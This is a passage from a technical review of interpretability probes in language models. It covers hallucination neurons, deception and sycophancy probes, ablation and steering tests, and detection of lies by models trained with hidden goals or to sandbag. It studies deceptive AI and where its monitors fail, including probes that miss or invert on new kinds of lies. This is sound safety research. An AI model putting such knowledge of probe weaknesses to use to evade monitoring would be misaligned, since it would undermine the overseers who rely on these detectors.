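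- *Correlation with other neurons.* For each selected neuron, find the unselected neuron that correlates most strongly with it. It is a warning sign if this correlation exceeds 0.7 for more than about 30% of the list.
- *Bootstrap stability.* Fit the probe at least five times, each time on training examples drawn at random with replacement. The average Jaccard overlap between the lists should be at least 0.7.
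- *L1 against L2.* Fit a probe with an L2 penalty and take equally many of its largest weights. At least half of the L1 list should be among them.
- *Control neurons.* Scale the selected neurons' activations by 0, 1 and 2 and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
- *Overlap across datasets and models.* Repeat the selection on other data and other models. A Jaccard overlap near zero suggests that the lists do not reflect a shared mechanism.

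Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. The table shows their results for the first three diagnostics on Gemma 3 4B.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average bootstrap overlap (Jaccard) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Also in the L2 top list | 1 | 2 | 0 |

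Every result is on the wrong side of its threshold, although BioASQ narrowly misses the one for stability.

Cavus and colleagues departed from the original selection method by fixing the penalty strength instead of tuning it, counting refusals as wrong answers, and keeping every neuron with a nonzero weight, including those with negative weights. *How It Works*, the documentation for Cavus's hprobes software, describes another version, which keeps the 5,000 neurons whose CETT varies most, standardises them, and selects only those with positive weights. These choices affect how many neurons are selected. For TriviaQA and Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues' percentage corresponds to about 35 neurons, Nguyen found 38, and Cavus and colleagues found 9 in their main run and 10 in the repeat run shown above.

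### Detection holds for factual questions

All three groups could detect hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B from a few neurons. Nguyen's probe correctly classified 76.5% of 780 new TriviaQA examples, almost the same as Gao and colleagues' 76.9%. Cavus and colleagues measured an AUROC (the AUC described earlier) of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open.

The re-examination reports stronger results than the original on TriviaQA and BioASQ. However, it compares how far its AUROC exceeds 0.5 with how far the original accuracy exceeded that of random neurons, and these are different quantities. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true and false answers, is closer to the original measure. On TriviaQA it was 71.2%, somewhat below the original 76.9%. The detection result therefore replicates but does not clearly improve.

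Their probes also transferred between datasets. The TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. The BioASQ probe was almost perfect on its own data but had an AUROC of only 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open. It may partly detect something specific to BioASQ, such as which types of question the model tends to get right.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models on a wider range of tasks and found much weaker transfer. They trained L1 probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the probe's own domain and 0.563 on the others. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions.

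Some probes were worse than chance on new tasks. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, meaning it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be hallucinations than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons may have opposite roles in different domains. A simpler possibility is that the neurons track which answer the model gives. Several of the tasks have a few fixed answers, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. If a model says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another, a neuron that tracks "yes" will predict errors in the first task and correct answers in the second.

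Probes can be similarly specific even within a single kind of output, such as citations. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained probes to detect false titles, authors, years, venues and document identifiers in references written by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. Each probe had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A probe trained on one kind of factual error may therefore be useless for another.

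### The list is not unique

Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one. Such correlations can arise by chance if there are few examples. Among p unrelated neurons measured on n examples, the largest correlation with any given neuron is roughly

√(2 ln(p) / n)

Among the 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the largest correlation expected by chance is 0.11 with 2,000 examples, 0.23 with 500 and 0.51 with 100. It reaches 0.7 only with about 50 examples. Cavus and colleagues began with 2,000 questions per dataset and then dropped those with mixed answers. Unless only a few dozen questions remained, chance cannot explain the correlations.

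The same formula applies to correlations with the label, so a short list of neurons can include some that fit the training data by chance. This is especially true for NQ-Open, where the real signal appears to be weak.

Two neurons that correlate at 0.7 are not necessarily interchangeable. If a selected neuron correlates at 0.5 with the label, a partner that correlates at 0.7 with that neuron could correlate anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97 with the label. For the strongest pair that Cavus and colleagues found, at 0.97, the range would be only 0.29 to 0.69. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner above 0.7. If nearly all do, perhaps because of CETT's shared denominator, the correlations would be little evidence about H-Neurons in particular. Refitting the probe without the selected neurons would test more directly whether other neurons can replace them.

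The stability results are rough because they come from only five fits per dataset. The lists are also so short that a single threshold is hard to apply. If two lists of four neurons differ in one neuron, their Jaccard overlap is 0.6, below the required 0.7. For lists of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means that two fits share about six neurons. That is far more than chance, but a second run would still replace several of the neurons an auditor found in the first. Vaddi and Vaddi found the same average overlap, 0.47, when they retrained their probes with different random seeds.

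The disagreement between the neuron lists from L1 (lasso) and L2 (ridge) probes is weaker evidence against H-Neurons specifically, because the two methods treat correlated neurons differently whatever the concept. Their lists also disagreed when Fan and colleagues tested them on parts of speech.

The overlap between the neuron lists for different datasets provides clearer evidence. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. Two probes with no neurons in common can therefore both detect hallucinations in the same data, which rules out a single set of hallucination neurons.

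In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated hallucinated from correct answers to medical questions. They tested whether the best-ranked neurons were unique by comparing them with random neurons from a single layer. The best-ranked neurons performed better mainly in sets smaller than about 50. By about 300 neurons, the two groups performed equally well.

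Part of this result comes from pooling four datasets on which the models' error rates differed greatly. Meditron, a medical model, was wrong on 74% of the questions in one dataset and 5% in another. A probe can score well on such a mixture by recognising which dataset a question came from, which should be easy from almost any few hundred neurons. The last column of the table shows the AUROC of a detector that uses only the question's dataset, calculated from the numbers of correct and hallucinated answers.

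| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The best evidence that hundreds of random neurons carry as much information as selected ones comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Recognising the dataset could account for nearly all of the probe's success on Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, but not on Llama-3.1-8B.

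Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted an L1 probe to one layer of this model, and it kept 3,046 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Gao and colleagues had found about nine in the whole model. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the data, the penalty and the preparation of the activations. A count of Llama's hallucination neurons is therefore meaningful only when all three are specified.

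The list of neurons also depends on how activity is measured. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons twice, once by CETT and once by a simpler value that uses only one factor of the gated activation. The probes had almost the same AUROC, but in each model the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

### What individual H-Neurons carry

It is less clear whether each H-Neuron carries information about truth. A neuron with a positive weight may be a suppressor, or it may be one that marks answer tokens, given how Gao and colleagues labelled the data. To show that a neuron encodes truth, a researcher would have to compare its activity on false and correct answers, using only the answer tokens.

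The neuron with the largest weight in Nguyen's probe, number 4288 in layer 20, illustrates the risk. It dropped out of the probe when Nguyen loosened the penalty, and it failed several causal tests. Lasso can produce this pattern when one unit partly summarises several others. A strong penalty limits the probe to a few units, so it keeps the summarising unit, which becomes redundant once a weaker penalty lets the probe use the others directly.

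Cavus and colleagues identified a better candidate, neuron 4146 in layer 16, which was on Gemma's lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Such overlap would be very unlikely if the lists were drawn at random from all 348,160 neurons. However, MedGemma is a version of Gemma, and the neuron could track another difference between right and wrong answers in these datasets, such as length. Cavus and colleagues do not claim that the neuron uniquely encodes hallucination, and they propose ablating it on its own as a next step.

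Gao and colleagues found that the signal as a whole predates fine-tuning. They applied the probes from the finished models to the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they still predicted hallucinations better than chance. In most models, fine-tuning had also changed the H-Neurons' parameters less than those of other neurons. These results show that the probe's combination of neurons has a fairly stable meaning, but a probe can transfer even if some of its neurons carry no information about truth.

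### Why would suppressing them lower accuracy?

If H-Neurons push a model towards false answers, suppressing them should make it more accurate. Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing them made it slightly less accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions, averaged over five runs.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Suppressed | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
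| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They interpret this as confirming that H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. That conclusion requires a comparison with random neurons, but their significance test compared suppression only with the unchanged model. In Gemma, suppressing H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point, or five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from suppressing H-Neurons.

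The reported p-value for Gemma, below 0.001, may also be too small. The five runs varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, but five separate samples of 500 questions would typically vary by about two points. The runs therefore probably used the same questions, and a test that pooled them would count repeated answers as independent evidence. Comparing the H-Neurons with many random sets of neurons would be more convincing.

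The drop in accuracy has several plausible explanations. Cavus and colleagues included neurons with negative weights, which the probe treats as evidence of a correct answer, so suppressing them could well make answers worse. They also scored refusals as wrong. If Gao and colleagues are right about over-compliance, suppression should make responses like "I don't know" more common, and this scoring would record that improvement as a loss of accuracy. Counting refusals and false answers separately would show whether this happened. The neurons could also help the model produce answers of any kind. Doubling their activations lowered accuracy too, which fits general disruption better than specific control over truthfulness.

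Two studies that tested hallucination more directly found almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi set the H-Neurons to zero in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had a similarly small effect. Vankadaru and colleagues ran 16 comparisons across four models and four datasets, and none showed a significant advantage over the controls. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. Some datasets contained fewer than 50 hallucinated test answers, and the interventions covered a single layer, so the tests could have missed a modest effect or one spread over several layers.

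The citation study provides the most favourable evidence. Chen and colleagues selected neurons for each field with an elastic net and stability selection, keeping those with positive weights in more than 60% of 20 subsamples. This left 30 to 224 of the 1.77 million neurons per field. They then set each field's neurons to zero and counted correct entries. The random control is the average of five trials.

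| Field | Unchanged | Its neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Identifier | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose noticeably for titles and authors, as expected if those neurons contribute to errors. It hardly changed for identifiers and fell for years and venues. Across the five fields, the advantage over random neurons had a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the standard error of the 6.5-point gain for titles is nearly six points if the two sets of references are treated as independent.

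Removing so few random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is surprising because Vaddi and Vaddi's random neurons had almost no effect. Unless that drop recurs in a larger test, the selected neurons' margin over random ones is weak evidence that they have a special role. Amplification had a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the title neurons' activations, title accuracy fell to 4.7%. But author accuracy fell to zero at the same time, and they ran the random control only for suppression, so amplifying the neurons may have disrupted the model's recall of references in general.

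## Truth, deception and sycophancy probes put to the test

Researchers have tested probes for truth, deception and sycophancy in much the same way as hallucination probes, though mostly with learned features, residual-stream coordinates and attention heads instead of MLP neurons. In the most direct of these tests, Tiwari and colleagues took a truth direction that affects a model's answers and asked whether the features with the largest weights produce that effect.

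### Two rankings of the same features

In the experiment introduced earlier, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was instructed to be deceptive while answering "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe was the truth direction of Bürger and colleagues. At layer 20, it separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation vector h as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the activation fᵢ of its feature. The probe's score is therefore approximately

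w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

and w · dᵢ is the coefficient of feature i. The first ranking orders the features by the absolute size of this coefficient, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe.

The second ranking ignores the probe and measures how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature:

Aᵢ = average of |∂M / ∂fᵢ|, where M = (model's score for "True") − (model's score for "False")

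A feature ranks high if a small change in its activation would strongly change the model's preference between the two answers.

Nearly 90% of the top features differ between the two rankings. Their top 16 have 2 features in common, their top 100 have 12 and their top 200 have 22. This overlap is still far more than the 0.02, 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance.

### What happened when they removed the features

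To ablate a feature, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. They then counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". They compared several sets of 16 features. For the shared set, they chose features that rank high on both lists, and had to go below the top 100 of each to find 16. For another set, they trained a mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. The mask accounts for how strongly each feature fires as well as its alignment, but it uses no information about the model's answers.

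| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the model's answers. Ablating the most aligned features flipped only about a third as many, although it removed more of the activation vector's length than ablating the shared set did (13.9% versus 5.7%). The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't indicate that it had stopped working.

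The gap between the shared and aligned features was smaller on new data. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, while 28 aligned features outside the shared set flipped 8.5%.

### Why bare weights fail here

The alignment ranking leaves out how strongly a feature fires. Suppose feature X has a coefficient of 0.5 and an activation of 1, while feature Y has a coefficient of 0.2 and an activation of 20. X ranks higher, but it contributes 0.5 to the score and Y contributes 4. Ranking learned features this way has the same scale problem as comparing unstandardised coefficients.

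The mask corrects for this, and only 3 of its 16 features are among the 16 most aligned. Ablating its features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The probe's weights, combined with activations, were therefore enough to find features that affect the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the problem to using the weights alone, not to probes in general. The mask's advantage may partly come from removing more of the activation vector, since it favours features that fire strongly. Ranking features by standardised coefficients would be a simpler correction and a useful comparison.

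The sensitivity ranking has a similar weakness. The model's answer may be very sensitive to a feature that is usually zero, but ablating it when it is zero changes nothing. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set does better because it keeps only features that are both active and aligned. This explanation is not fully convincing, because neither ranking takes activation into account.

The shared features may have more to do with the word "True" than with whether a statement is true. Ablating them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so more of those answers could flip, but they also flipped at a higher rate (12% versus 4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. The ablation also barely changed the probe's score. The sensitivity ranking selects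 features that affect the choice between the two words, so some of them may promote "True".

The experiment may also have involved little deception. A model that always lied would get every answer wrong, but this one got 40% right and answered "True" to 89% of the statements. The ablations are better evidence of which features control the answer than of which ones represent an intention to deceive.

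The results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and mainly from one task. Even within that task, ablating shared features flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations but none in two of the twelve categories.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a Qwen3-8B probe for code that cheats on its tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of this probe's score, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating the top-ranked features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. A ranking of learned features can't explain a probe whose signal the autoencoder mostly loses. Checking how much of the score survives takes little work and should come before any such ranking.

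### Fine-tuning the "bad neurons" of sycophancy

O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote that larger weights correspond to more important features, used a weight ranking to decide which parameters of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to fine-tune. Their method has these steps:

1. Train a probe on learned features from several layers to distinguish sycophantic answers from others.
2. For each layer, multiply the direction of every feature by its probe weight and add the results. This gives one vector per layer.
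3. Take the entries with the largest absolute values across all the layers, about 3% of the total.
4. Fine-tune only the parameters that belong to those entries.

The paper calls the selected entries MLP neurons, but the vectors have the width of the MLP's input, so each entry corresponds to a residual-stream coordinate.

The choice of parameters supports the same conclusion. For each selected index i, the researchers trained the i-th column of the two matrices that lead into the MLP and the i-th row of the matrix that leads out of it. In the layout used by PyTorch, the standard software, every neuron in the layer reads from coordinate i and writes to it through these parameters. Training neuron i would have required the i-th row of the first two matrices and the i-th column of the third. In this layout, the fine-tuning therefore changed a small part of every neuron in a layer instead of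 the whole of a few neurons. If the code used the opposite layout, it would have trained neuron i, but that choice would be arbitrary because coordinate i and neuron i share only an index.

The study compares this method with a version that uses an ordinary probe on the raw activations. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer, so lower is better.

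| Model and topic | Before fine-tuning | Feature probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| 2B, philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| 2B, politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| 9B, language research | 98.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| 9B, philosophy | 98.7 | 60.8 | 69.6 |
| 9B, politics | 74.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 |

Sycophancy fell on two topics and rose on politics in both models, although the paper's text lists politics among the improvements. The models tuned with the feature probe also became more willing to accept delusional statements. The 2B model's scores of about 50% are not clear successes either, because a model choosing at random between the two possible answers would get the same score.

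The results give little support for this particular list of coordinates. O'Brien and colleagues report that the two probes' largest weights differ strongly, yet fine-tuning worked about as well with either probe. Several lists may be equally good, or the choice of coordinates may hardly matter. Fine-tuning the same number of random coordinates would help to decide between these explanations, but the tables compare the method only with the original models, training on synthetic data and a method that tunes 48 attention heads.

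The probe's weights for layer 20 hardly changed when the researchers trained it on that layer together with different combinations of other layers. This result does not show whether the same coordinates would rank high with new examples.

### Accurate probes that steer badly

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head outputs a vector, so a probe has no single coefficient for it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate probe for each head and ranked the heads by accuracy.

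They looked at cases where a model answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user expresses doubt. In Gemma 3 4B, probes detected these switches with up to 99.6% accuracy from the residual stream and 97.3% from the MLPs. They then tried to prevent the switches by steering, which means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that became wrong.

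| Part steered and direction | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Top heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In the MLPs, the directions of probes that detected sycophancy almost perfectly were no better than random directions at reducing it.

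Steering the top heads worked better, but mainly in Llama. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that the number of switches fell from 44 to 21 in Llama but only from 35 to 31 in Gemma. The random control also tests the direction more than the choice of heads. Showing that ranking heads by accuracy helps would require a comparison with randomly chosen heads steered along their own probe directions.

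About a third of Gemma's top 32 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 32 for truthfulness. Steering along the truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from giving in to the user. A list of heads for one concept would therefore be a poor substitute for the other list.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) calculated six measures for attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, such as how widely each head spreads its attention and how strong its output is. They then ablated the heads and measured how the model's predictions changed.

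Head 7 in layer 30 had the most sycophancy-specific effect when ablated, but none of the six measures had singled it out. Ablating head 12 in layer 26 had almost no effect, even though its attention changed more than any other head's when the model was sycophantic. Jain and colleagues conclude that this change in attention is a consequence of the sycophantic state and not a cause. These results show that measures taken without intervening can both miss an important component and highlight an unimportant one, but they don't directly test a weight ranking because the six measures are not probe weights.

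Ablating heads one at a time can also mislead about their combined effect. When the researchers ablated six high-priority heads together, the effect was 17–24% of the sum of the individual effects. Even the top ten heads together accounted for less than 5% of a layer's effect on the output.

The same study gave the model different personalities to produce three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Linear probes told these apart perfectly from layer 14 on. But removing the 32 main directions of each kind had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Adding just eight directions to a neutral run, however, reproduced on average 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking. The directions can therefore produce that behaviour, but the model does not depend on them, probably because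 it represents the same information elsewhere.

### How many directions does deception have?

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the direction a deception probe finds is the only relevant one. They had models from the Qwen 2.5 family argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Probe accuracy was near chance for the smallest models, 70–80% for larger ones and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

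The researchers then removed the probe's direction from every activation vector:

h′ = h − (h · u) u, where u = w / ‖w‖

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

This does not mean that a model has 100 separate mechanisms for deception, because the procedure can overcount, as the earlier suppressor example shows. Unit 1 responds to deception and length, unit 2 responds only to length, and the probe gives them weights of 0.78 and −0.47. Removing that direction leaves only the combination 0.47x₁ + 0.78x₂, which still has a correlation of 0.21 with the label. A second probe would therefore find another "deception direction", even though only unit 1 responds to deception. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, removing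 a filter does not remove the whole pattern.

The result is still strong evidence against a unique list of deception units. Each round trains a new probe, whose largest weights can fall on different units. If the second or tenth probe is nearly as accurate as the first, there is little reason to call only the first probe's top units the deception units.

Some of the directions may also have nothing to do with deception. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that writing a wrong argument on request may not be true deception. Arguments for wrong answers could differ from arguments for correct ones in other ways, such as how specific or confidently worded they are.

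### Different lies favour different probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the best probe for detecting deception depends on the kind of deception. This makes a list of deception units less useful, because the same units may not detect every kind of lie. They gave Gemma-2-9B the same factual statements after an honest or a deceptive instruction, and trained each probe to detect which instruction the model had received. They varied the instructions to cover 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion and concealment.

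Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated datasets for each kind of deception, and the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance.

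However, the 16 probes' scores are not independent. They fall into four groups, and the six probes in one group have an average correlation of 0.85. The evidence therefore fits several overlapping signals better than a separate signal for every kind of lie.

A probe can even get the sign wrong on a new kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) applied a logistic probe to four kinds of lie from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For comparison, it also trained a probe within each dataset, using activations from a follow-up question. The table gives the AUROC at the deeper of the two layers tested.

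| Lie | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| About being a human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, reversing the transferred probe's output would raise the AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87, so the score carries information about these lies, but with the opposite sign. This may be because a denial of hazardous knowledge resembles a polite refusal, which probably counted as honest in most of the training data. A positive weight in this probe does not reliably indicate that a unit represents deception. Moustafa and colleagues found that learned features performed about as well as ordinary activations, so using them did not solve the problem.

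The difference between lying on instruction and lying spontaneously seems smaller. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found a direction for each kind of lying in Llama 3.1 70B by subtracting the average activations for honest answers from those for deceptive ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up statements and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 means identical and chance is about 0.01.

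Such directions are clearly related, but rankings of their entries could still differ greatly. If the entries were normally distributed and the cosine similarity were 0.5, the top 1% of entries in each vector would share only about a tenth of their members. With this model's 8,192 coordinates, the two lists of 82 would have about eight in common.

A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98.0% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with at most 89.3% accuracy, but their directions generally worked better for steering. The best token position also differed between classification and steering. On spontaneous deception, a probe at the last token of the prompt was only 53.0% accurate, barely above chance. Yet directions from that position were the most effective for steering, and Luikham could use them to make the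 model more or less deceptive. A researcher who ranked positions by probe accuracy would have ruled out the best one for steering.

### A weight ranking that did not transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested a weight ranking directly in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, whereas the studies above compare whole probes. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

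The researchers ranked the first 100 principal components by standardised coefficient, instead of ranking the model's own coordinates. Principal components are new axes for the activations, chosen so that they are uncorrelated in the training data and the first ones have the most variance. Because the components are uncorrelated, near-copies and suppressors cannot distort this ranking as they can with ordinary units.

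Using only the top-ranked components still did not help. The resulting probe transferred about as well as the full probe, which had an AUROC of 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Other components of the same activations worked much better. Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the new datasets to search for the best ones, and 8 to 15 components were enough to reach about 0.93 and 0.83, even though the probe's weights were still trained on role-playing alone.

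The large coefficients identified components that predict deception in the role-playing data, but those components probably also reflect features of the scenarios that are missing elsewhere. Standardising and removing collinearity therefore do not make a ranking valid for new kinds of deception.

A language model found some of the better components without labels from the new datasets. It read the training texts with the highest and lowest values of each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUROC of 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better when they used a few directions that distinguish the model's personas. Neither finding shows that the probed model uses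 these components or directions, and Yoo and Skapars did not ablate their components.

### Good detection without a single list

Deception probes can generalise, despite these failures. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* described probes trained on 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, which differed in topic, format and kind of falsehood. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% and 98.0% on two tests of sabotage by AI agents. Detection kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

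The probes also worked when the text alone could not reveal a lie. The researchers took eight models trained to have hidden goals, and compared false denials of these goals with honest denials of goals the models didn't have. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. The lowest was 63%, for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this model may not "believe" it has the goal unless it sees an example of its own behaviour.

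Probes with ordinary coefficients also did well. One detector averaged the outputs of logistic probes from several layers, and on most of the larger models it came within 0.05 of the more complex designs. But on the open model Kimi K3, it reached 0.89 while the best nonlinear probes reached 0.98. All of these probes detect statements that the model believes to be false. Deception is broader, since a true statement can also mislead.

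These results fit the evidence that lies differ from one another. Suppose there are four kinds of lie, and each activates a different neuron that is silent on all other texts. A probe with equal weights on the four neurons detects every lie. But each neuron detects only one kind, so calling any of them a "deception neuron" would be misleading. A probe trained on only one kind of lie would give all its weight to one neuron, and its list of neurons would omit the other three.

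A broader dataset improves the detector by covering more kinds of lie, but a short list of units from that detector may still leave out those that respond to rare kinds, because lasso tends to drop units that seldom fire. If one kind makes up 1% of the lies in a dataset that is half lies, dropping the unit that detects it lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.
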